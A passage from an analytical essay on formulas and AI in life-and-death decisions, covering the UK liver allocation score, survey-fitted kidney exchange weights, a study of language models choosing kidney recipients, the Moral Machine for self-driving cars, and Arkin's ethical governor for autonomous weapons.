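The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but Priya may be able to get a transplant later. If another suitable liver arrives in a year, giving the first one to David could save them both, while giving it to Priya would probably leave David to die. Someone who cares about total years of life could therefore still put David first.

This defence fails if somebody sicker joins the list every time a liver becomes available. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. PSC Support, a charity for people with the disease, believes that its members wait longer than others. In its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, patients describe their time on the list as "years lost" and "just existing". The score measures only survival, so it counts a year of severe illness at home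 the same as a year of good health.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) found that the score moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out death rates across age groups. The evening out suggests that older patients had previously been more likely to die. The change was an improvement if fairness means giving everyone on the list a similar chance of staying alive, but it may have been a step back if a death at 30 is worse than one at 62. As with the risk scores in court, we cannot settle which standard is right by collecting more data.

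### Faulty predictions and the review

The model also predicted that, without a transplant, a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer. Doctors found this absurd, and *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported it in *The Lancet*. Patients with cancer therefore appeared to need a transplant less, and they rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

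The fault was hard to spot because the designers had used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, each based on a different group of people, and each equation looked reasonable on its own. Researchers had to run imaginary patients through both to see the problem.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, surgeons and physicians in Leeds and London, defended the score in a 2023 letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader of Narayanan and colleagues' article summarised this defence: young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could be a good reason for some cancer patients to wait, but it doesn't make it plausible that cancer itself prolongs life.

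The *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who found out by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Her doctors knew little about it, and health service staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She eventually found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and used it to see how strongly age affected the result. She could not appeal against the score, and her doctors could not override it.

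NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the scheme several times. It re-estimated the weights in October 2022 to deal with the cancer problem. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, even though the data had shown a statistically significant link with survival. So people were already overruling the fitted model, but they did it for all patients at once rather than case by case.

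Some evidence suggests that the scheme saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that patients did no worse after their transplants. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, though the pandemic disrupted part of this period. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of any improvement came from sharing livers nationally or from measuring need better, since the score barely distinguishes between patients' prospects after a transplant.

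In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked the service to publish the calculation, have experts check it, reconsider the weight given to age and include quality of life. A review committee then drafted recommendations for a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and stop using unadjusted age. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool that lets people calculate scores themselves.

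The score could account for quality of life by giving extra priority to patients who are suffering now, which would help people like PSC Support's members. It could instead favor patients who will be healthier after a transplant, but that could put disabled people at a disadvantage. The committee wanted current quality of life to count as part of a patient's need, but noted that doctors lack well-tested ways of measuring it.

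Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* around the turn of the year that the committee had finished its work. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had exposed the cancer problem, would lead the changes. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public guide, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described matching by the existing score.

### Turning the public's choices into weights

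Someone had to choose the five-year limit, and few members of the public knew about it. An alternative is to ask people which patients they would treat and work out the weights from their answers. Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020).

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors. A husband may be unable to give a kidney to his wife, and a sister unable to give one to her brother. If the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife, both patients can have transplants. With hundreds of pairs, a computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets may tie, and the computer then needs a way to choose between them.

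Freedman's team described imaginary patients by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers asked 289 people to choose who should get the kidney in each pair, then converted the answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams:

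share of people choosing A over B = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B).

Suppose 80 per cent of people choose patient A over patient B, and 75 per cent choose B over C. Then A's weight must be four times B's, and B's three times C's, which gives weights of 12, 3 and 1. These imply that 12 out of 13 people, or 92 per cent, would choose A over C. If only 85 per cent do, no weights fit all three results exactly, so the computer finds the weights that come closest.

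The weights never reduce the number of transplants, because the computer uses them only to choose between sets that tie for the most transplants. Suppose one set would treat an A and a C, and another would treat two Bs. The first wins, 12 + 1 = 13 to 3 + 3 = 6. If A's weight were 4, the first set would lose, 5 to 6.

In the team's simulations, however, the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the eight kinds of patient stayed the same. Using an order had a large effect compared with prioritising no one. The kinds of patient that the public favoured received more kidneys, and the others received fewer.

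That is a problem when public opinion is divided. If 55 per cent of people would choose B over C, a computer that follows the weights will choose B in every tie between the two, although almost half the public would have chosen C. If the computer broke ties at random, C-type patients would win about half of them.

### Correcting people's choices

People's choices can also reflect ignorance or prejudice, so Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to correct a model fitted to those choices before anyone relies on it. They call their method a hybrid because people supply the features and a computer learns how to combine them.

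They took the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Later research supported him. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to make similar predictions about kidneys:

- To correct for ignorance, researchers give people different amounts of relevant information and measure how their choices change.
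- To correct for confusion, they describe each patient by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them.
- To correct for bias, they leave out features such as race and wealth. They then check whether, for example, black patients still receive fewer kidneys than otherwise similar white patients, and adjust the model if they do.

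In their early surveys, the vast majority of people agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost everyone thought that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants.

The obvious objection is that deciding what counts as a fault is itself a moral judgement. Suppose people give a heavy drinker lower priority until researchers tell them that alcoholism runs in families. The new fact may have corrected their ignorance or distracted them from the patient's responsibility for his own choices. Deciding which it did requires a view about what people deserve.

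Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that new information counts only if people themselves see it as relevant. Relying on people's own standards works well for race, where almost everyone agrees. It works less well for confusion, which they admit can be hard to tell from a reasonable belief that one feature matters more when others are present. A researcher who corrects for strong emotion also sides against Railton, who thinks feelings can reflect real experience.

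The method also needs a lot of data. Three features with two values each give 8 kinds of patient and 28 pairs, but nine such features give 512 kinds and 130,816 pairs. Researchers can ask about only a small fraction of these and must guess the rest, including unusual combinations that nobody has considered.

### Language models choose a patient

A language model needs no survey because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training had taught nine models to choose as people do. The team, mostly from Pennsylvania State University, presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024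 or 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

The researchers compared the models with people from three earlier studies. One asked people to choose between 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. The others were Freedman's survey and the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. None of the studies required participants to have medical training.

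When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually chose the same patient as most people did. They matched the majority less often when the patients differed in number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer dependants.

Larger differences appeared when the models had to weigh one feature against another. In Freedman's 28 pairs, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, no matter how ill that patient was or how much they drank. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally cared more about age than drinking, but they could still favour a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

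Not every model behaved like this, and two of the Gemini models ranked the eight kinds of patient in the same order as people did. But the fixed preferences matter for the argument from information because some models in these tests ignored features that the researchers had explicitly given them, even though language models may be able to detect features that no designer listed.

The models' choices also matched people's when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often differed from the majority's in controversial cases. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. A hospital that tested a model only on easy cases could wrongly conclude that its choices reflected the public's values.

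### Why a coin flip can be informative

The researchers also repeated the 14 choices with a third option, to flip a coin. People used it regularly, but the models almost never did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku left the choice open most often, though much less often than people did.

Whether this counts against the models depends on what a coin flip means. If one patient scores 0.52 and the other 0.50, flipping a coin loses an average of only 0.01 compared with choosing the higher score, whereas it loses 0.4 if they score 0.9 and 0.1. A small difference may also be meaningless. In the earlier ventilator example, the older patient came first only if the weight on survival was above one half. A committee unsure whether that weight should be 0.48 or 0.52 has no good reason to prefer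 either patient, and a coin at least gives each an equal chance.

A coin flip can also express a moral view. Someone who flips a coin between two patients who differ only in their number of children may believe that this number should not count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg included a coin-flip option in their surveys because it shows which differences people consider important. Without it, people who saw no important difference would still have to choose a patient, and a fitted model might treat their arbitrary choice as a preference.

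But people also flip a coin when the choice isn't close. In the human data that Dickerson and colleagues used, coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the 14 pairs, including pairs in which most people found one patient clearly more deserving. As Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome. That is understandable in a survey, but a doctor who flipped a coin when one patient had a much stronger claim would be failing that patient.

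Ideally, then, a model would be undecided in the right cases, but this seems hard to teach. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices from each person. When the models had to pick a patient, the best one improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same choices. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

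If a model always picks one patient, a tired surgeon can't tell from its output when a case is close enough to need a second opinion. The liver score has the same limitation, since a patient with a score of 3.01 always comes before one with 3.00. The British scheme already uses a random draw to send about 10 per cent of the livers that reach the main list to a separate group of patients with what the British Liver Trust describes as other liver problems of lower priority. NHS Blood and Transplant could use a similar draw when the difference between two scores is too small to be meaningful.

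### What people noticed and what the score improved

The patients who objected to the five-year limit in 2015 believed that it is worse to die young, and saw that the formula left this out. Doctors didn't need statistics to doubt that cancer prolongs life. In both cases, people's sense of what mattered or what was plausible exposed a fault that the designers had missed. But neither group could tell by intuition how large the effects were, so they needed simulations and Harrison's calculator.

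Doctors' discretion may also have helped some of the patients whom the score disadvantages. Centres still allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. It wants centres to keep this power until a new scheme has proved fair. The patients who would otherwise have received those livers may disagree, but no score exists to identify them.

Under the old arrangement, even a good doctor choosing the sickest patient in Leeds could not know that someone in Birmingham was closer to death. A national list removes that kind of luck, and a fixed score prevents surgeons from favouring patients they like. But a national list could use a simpler score, so its benefit doesn't justify the particular formula Britain chose.

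A formula also makes some mistakes easier to find and correct. Once the service changed the cancer equations, the correction applied to every patient, whereas a bias in the habits of seven transplant centres might have gone unnoticed for decades. But a mistake in a formula affects everyone until someone fixes it. In September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in the matching results, and it took eight days to remove. Other agreed changes have waited more than five years. PSC Support therefore wants an appeals process immediately, and argues that it can work only if patients can see and understand their own scores.

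## Unavoidable car crashes: public preferences as a rule for machines

Rachel Freedman's team based its weights for allocating kidneys on the choices of 289 people. Researchers who study self-driving cars have collected choices from millions and turned them into a rule that a car could apply in a crash. Nobody can override or appeal such a rule in the fraction of a second before the car hits someone, so people have to get it right beforehand.

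### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of a website that showed visitors accidents involving a self-driving car. In one, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of 13 accidents. The site spread online and gathered 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

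The accidents varied in nine ways: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. To measure the effect of age, for example, the researchers subtracted how often visitors spared old characters from how often they spared young ones. The other features varied between accidents, so their influence should roughly cancel out. The difference was 0.49, which means that when visitors had to choose between young and old, they spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent.

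Sparing younger people was among the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives. Visitors also favoured women, athletes and executives, though less strongly. When the researchers ranked individual characters, babies came first and criminals ranked below dogs.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters based on how similar their preferences were. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the Southern cluster, made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters.

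The visitors chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the tech-savvy people who will buy driverless cars first. But the cars also put pedestrians who will never own one at risk.

### A vote among models

Some of the same researchers wanted to use the answers to make decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) began with 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors. For each visitor, they fitted a model that scores an outcome by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model, which a car could store and apply almost instantly. The car would use this model only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to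 do.

Suppose a car averages the preferences of three voters. Nadia wants as few deaths as possible, Omar cares only about deaths among children, and Paul cares only about deaths among people crossing legally. Each voter's model gives an outcome one penalty point for every death the voter counts, and the car takes the path with the lowest average penalty.

| Path | Who dies | Nadia | Omar | Paul | Average |
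|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Two children crossing legally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Straight on | Six adults crossing illegally | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Right | One child crossing legally and two adults crossing illegally | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

The car turns right, although none of the three principles supports that. Nadia would have gone left, and Omar and Paul would have gone straight on. If the three had simply voted for a path, the car would have gone straight on by two votes to one.

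The verdict could be rational, since someone who held all three principles might also turn right, just as most people in the war study compromised between civilians and soldiers. But nobody in this example holds all three, so if the child's parents asked why the car hit her, the manufacturer could say only that this path had the lowest average.

The verdict also depends on the size of the weights. If Omar's and Paul's models gave two points per death instead of one, going straight on would win, with an average of 2 against 2.33 for turning right. In Noothigattu and colleagues' method, people who answer more predictably tend to get larger weights, so someone who rigidly follows one feature has more influence than someone who hesitates between several.

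The researchers checked the averaged model against a vote among the separate models. The two agreed in 98 per cent of cases with two options and 95 per cent of cases with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information about the models, but not that the models describe the voters well. Each visitor had made about 14 choices, from which the researchers had to estimate weights for 23 features. They conceded that 14 choices may be too few for accurate models, and pointed to later work that improves the models by assuming that different people's weights follow a common pattern. Some visitors may also have been poorly informed or answered carelessly, but the researchers expected much of that noise to cancel out when they combined the models. Averaging does reduce random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

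### What happens to minorities

Averaging can also give a minority less than proportional influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simplified population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and the averaged arrow lies between them. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the majority's arrow and the averaged one, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

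Suppose the minority is a quarter of the population. If the groups agree about half of all cases, their arrows are at right angles, and the averaged arrow lies about 18 degrees from the majority's. The minority then gets its way in 18 ÷ 90, or about 20 per cent, of the disputes. Its share shrinks as the groups disagree more. If they agree about only a sixth of cases, the angle is 150 degrees and the minority's share falls to about 9 per cent.

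People could also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues found that a majority can always succeed at this. Whenever neither the majority nor the minority can gain by changing its reported weights, the majority wins every dispute.

One alternative is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's weights. A group making up a quarter of the population would then decide a quarter of the disputes, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. But two identical crashes could end differently because the car drew different voters, so the algorithm would lose the consistency that was supposed to be its advantage.

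### The German rule and the missing third option

Germany's transport ministry had meanwhile appointed a commission of lawyers, scientists, and industry and church representatives to address the problem. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. The rules put human life ahead of animal life, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. But in an unavoidable accident, according to a summary by the Australian transport research body iMOVE, the rules forbid "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save more.

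Awad and colleagues noted that the ban clashes with the strong public preference for sparing the young. They did not think governments had to follow the public, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

The clash may be smaller than it looks, because the Moral Machine website made visitors choose who would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked more than 2,300 people in Britain and the United States how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80 per cent also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

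A forced choice shows which option someone leans toward, but not whether they think the difference between the options should count at all. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the website that makes people choose between black and white victims. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg included a coin flip option in their kidney surveys for the same reason.

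In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and his colleagues objected that the new survey was biased too, because its first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. The survey could instead have described equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a third option that mentioned killing. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who were obeying it.

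The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted a slider for each feature after their 13 decisions. The middle position meant that the feature should not count. It was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the accidents. For age, most people still favoured the young. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's forced choices, which may have drawn people back towards those choices.

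The results of both methods favor cars ignoring gender, fitness and status, and the German rule has more public support on these points than the original experiment suggested. The results differ on age, so a government that wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which way of asking the question was fair.

Equal treatment is also an incomplete instruction. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring their gender does not determine which one it hits. The car still needs a default, such as braking and staying in its lane.

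### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a policy or choosing a car for themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published the following year. Participants generally thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and on average they still thought so when they imagined a family member in the car with them. But they preferred to ride in a car that would protect its passengers, even if 10 or 20 pedestrians would die.

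The researchers call this a social dilemma because each person gains by doing what makes everyone worse off. Suppose a city of a million people, who all ride and walk equally often, has ten crashes a year that set one passenger against ten pedestrians. Your yearly risk of dying in one, in deaths per million, depends on your own car and everyone else's:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
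|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 10 | 110 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 100 |

You are safer in a car that protects you, whatever other people do. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 100 in a million instead of 10.

The preference for protection may not be purely selfish. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants were slightly more willing to buy the car that minimised deaths when they imagined riding alone, but preferred the protective car when they imagined having companions with them. Many people think that parents have a special duty to protect their children, and a utilitarian formula leaves that duty out. It is less clear that a manufacturer should fulfil this duty for parents by sacrificing ten strangers, some of whom may be children too.

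A government could solve the social dilemma by requiring every car to minimise deaths. But as Bonnefon and colleagues point out, self-driving cars can reduce deaths only if people are willing to use them. If the requirement put enough buyers off a safer technology, it could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

### Choosing between risks

Real cars rarely face a choice between two certain outcomes. Awad and colleagues admitted it was unrealistic to assume that a car knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die. Noothigattu and colleagues listed the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among the limitations of their system. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) goes further and calls the use of trolley problems for self-driving cars a "(mis-)use" of a philosophical thought experiment.

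The objection is right about the scenarios, but cars still have to make trade-offs. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Suppose moving towards the truck lowers the cyclist's chance of dying from 4 in a billion to 2 in a billion, but raises the passenger's from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion. Over a billion such journeys, two fewer cyclists and one more passenger would die on average. A car programmed to value all lives equally would therefore move over, unlike one programmed to value its passenger's life more than twice as much as the cyclist's.

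Choosing where a car sits in its lane doesn't involve pushing anyone off a footbridge, and few people would have a strong feeling about it. Yet the lane setting will determine who dies, as surely as a choice in the Moral Machine does. Intuitions about a single dramatic crash are a poor guide to choosing it, partly because people may accept small risks for the sake of others while rejecting a certain sacrifice. Calculation has an advantage here because a person can't feel the difference between a risk of 2 in a billion and one of 4 in a billion.

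Calculating risk also makes the German rule harder to apply. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact. A car that predicted deaths as accurately as possible would therefore consider age, and might steer towards the young adult because he would probably survive. It would then be using a personal feature to decide whom to endanger, even though its calculation weighted both lives equally. If the car ignored age, it would probably kill more people.

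### A rule set in advance and a reflex

A human driver whose brakes fail has no time to deliberate. If she swerves into a pedestrian, people may pity her, but they would not usually accuse her of having decided that the pedestrian should die. A programmer who programs a car to make the same swerve has months to think and consult others, and his decision applies to every car that runs the software.

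This difference justifies holding the programmer to a higher standard. We can excuse a reflex without approving of it, but the people who write a rule need reasons they are willing to give to those it endangers. Unlike one frightened driver's swerve, a rule also affects people before any crash. If cars are programmed to put old people at greater risk, every old person who crosses a road is subject to that policy, even if no car ever hits them.

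Having no rule isn't necessarily better. Engineers who know that a car will face such situations and leave its behaviour to chance have also made a decision in advance. And people can judge a rule, unlike a reflex, before they know whom it will hurt. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be among the five or the one has a reason to want cars to save the five. The same reasoning might support favouring the young, since everyone who grows old was young first, but it would not support favouring executives or men.

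A panicked swerve is a reflex and hardly a moral judgement, let alone the considered perception that Ross had in mind. A car that follows a rule therefore doesn't replace a driver's moral intuition in the way that a liver score replaces a doctor's. People's intuitions matter earlier, when they decide which rule to accept.

### How much the public's answers should count

Bonnefon and colleagues suggest comparing the level of agreement among experts with that among the public. If experts agree and the public is divided, governments should follow the experts and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree, a public consensus may settle the matter, provided that it holds when the question is asked in different ways and does not reflect prejudice.

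On this test, cars should ignore gender and status, because the German commission and most of the public reject those distinctions when people are given that option. Whether cars should save more lives is a good question for the public to decide, since the commission left it open and public support was strong under every method. Public preferences about age fail the test because they change with the question asked, so the commission's ban on considering age should stand unless better evidence overturns it.

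The test doesn't settle whether to protect passengers or other road users. People answer this differently as citizens than as buyers. The German commission could not agree on it, so its rules left the question open. In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to put those rules into effect, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Manufacturers are very reluctant to discuss the question, according to a 2021 study that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, and any answer could alienate either their customers or everyone else. Industry experts favour passengers more than the general population does. If manufacturers settle the question privately through details such as a car's position in its lane, pedestrians and cyclists will have no say in how much risk they bear.

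## Lethal force in war: emotion, restraint and rules

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without direct human control. Unlike a self-driving car, it kills when it works as designed. Navies already use such weapons for narrow purposes. The Phalanx gun on American and British warships can track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. The moral dispute is mostly about weapons that would choose which people to kill.

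Two rules in the laws of war cause most of the difficulty. Distinction requires fighters to aim only at combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Soldiers often have to apply both rules within seconds, while frightened or angry.

### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to protect himself. A robot can hold its fire because an army can accept losing it, and it doesn't act out of anger or revenge. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this may be one reason an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner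 in 1988. A machine could be designed without this weakness, and it could combine data from many sensors faster than a person.

For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relied on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
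| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. That fits Arkin's argument, although heavy combat may cause both the anger and the abuse. His standard is that a machine should do better than the average soldier, and he doesn't claim that it would be perfect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* calls parts of his design dated but accepts that standard.

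Many atrocities do not come from a soldier's emotions, however. Arkin's own list of causes includes unclear orders, pressure for a high body count and a belief that killing civilians will help win the war. He replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a machine can carry out a commander's orders without sharing his reasons. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the philosopher Günther Anders's fear that people could be used "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they could not imagine, and soldiers in that position may do terrible things without hatred.

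Emotion can also hold soldiers back. Arkin cites a Second World War study of 400 American infantrymen in which 80 per cent had the chance to fire at enemy positions and only 15 per cent did. Historians have since questioned whether its author, S. L. A. Marshall, collected the data he claimed. But if reluctance to kill is at all common, replacing soldiers with weapons that have no emotions would remove that reluctance as well as the desire for revenge.

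### How the ethical governor would check a strike

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of what they call an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and works roughly as follows:

1. It collects the evidence about the target, including what it is, how certain the identification is and what is nearby.
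2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions that programmers have taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders positively require an attack on this target. If they don't, the weapon holds its fire even though nothing forbids shooting.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm. If every combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

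The team tested the prototype in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real incident in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because attacking the site was prohibited.

A rule about cemeteries is easy to write if the machine has a map, but other rules are harder. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians and turning treaties into a form a computer can use among the unsolved problems. The check on civilian harm also needs a limit, which somebody has to choose before the mission. Suppose a large bomb would almost certainly destroy a target but kill 12 civilians, while a small missile would have an 80 per cent chance of destroying it and kill two. With a limit of three civilian deaths, the governor would permit only the missile. With a limit of one, it would permit neither.

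Arkin also designed a component that simulates guilt. If a strike does more damage than the machine predicted, the component raises a number, and once that number is high enough, the machine loses the use of its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. The machine doesn't feel guilt, but Arkin evidently thought that guilt usefully makes soldiers more cautious after a mistake, and that a list of prohibitions would not do this on its own.

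### What Petrov inferred and what he felt

The usual example of a human overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

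He later gave several reasons. An American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, since nobody starts a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. These are inferences, and a computer could make them too. Suppose that false alarms are ten times as common as real attacks, that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms show so few. The odds that the warning is real are then

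1/10 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 1/500.

The warning system checked whether the signal looked like a launch, but not whether an attack of that size made sense. The case therefore supports one premise of the argument from information, that designers leave out things that matter. It gives less support to the claim that emotions supply what is missing, because Petrov could put the missing fact into words.

Petrov also told reporters that he had a funny feeling in his gut, and that he was no more than 50 per cent sure. Nobody can now tell whether the feeling drew on his years of working with such systems, as Railton's account of emotional learning would suggest, or came from dread of helping to start a nuclear war. That dread would have been just as strong if the missiles had been real. People remember Petrov because he was right, but we can't tell from one success how often officers with similar feelings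 would be wrong.

### How many civilian deaths are excessive?

Unlike Petrov's question, the one Israel's leaders faced in September 2003 had no factual answer. Shlomo Brody writes in the journal Sapir that the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin had gathered with his senior men in a three-storey apartment building in Gaza. Israel could kill them all with a bomb large enough to bring down the building, but dozens of civilians might also die.

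Avi Dichter, the head of Israel's internal security service, thought the strike was proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the military chief of staff, opposed it. An earlier strike on another Hamas leader had killed more than a dozen noncombatants, and Yaalon asked whether he would be able to look at himself in the mirror. Each man had a parent who was the only one in the family to survive the Holocaust. Yaalon had learned from his mother that Jews must not be killed and must not kill others. Dichter had concluded that he must never let anyone kill a Jew for being a Jew.

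Prime Minister Ariel Sharon cancelled the large bomb. Israel instead fired a smaller missile at the third floor, where intelligence officials believed the Hamas men were meeting. They were on the first floor and escaped. The defence minister then ruled out firing at their cars, because civilians were likely to be hurt.

Calculation could have helped analysts estimate the probability that the leaders were on each floor and the number of deaths each weapon would cause. But the treaty that sets out the proportionality rule, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, gives no number for "excessive" and no method for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. Suppose the large bomb would kill 50 civilians, and the Hamas leaders, if they lived, would organise attacks that killed 100 Israelis. Under a rule that counts all lives equally, the strike would be justified. But if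 the leaders' replacements would carry out attacks that killed 80 people anyway, the strike would save only 20 and would not be justified under that rule. No one had data to predict how effective the replacements would be. A rule that gave extra weight to a country's own citizens, as many people think a government should, might justify the strike in both cases.

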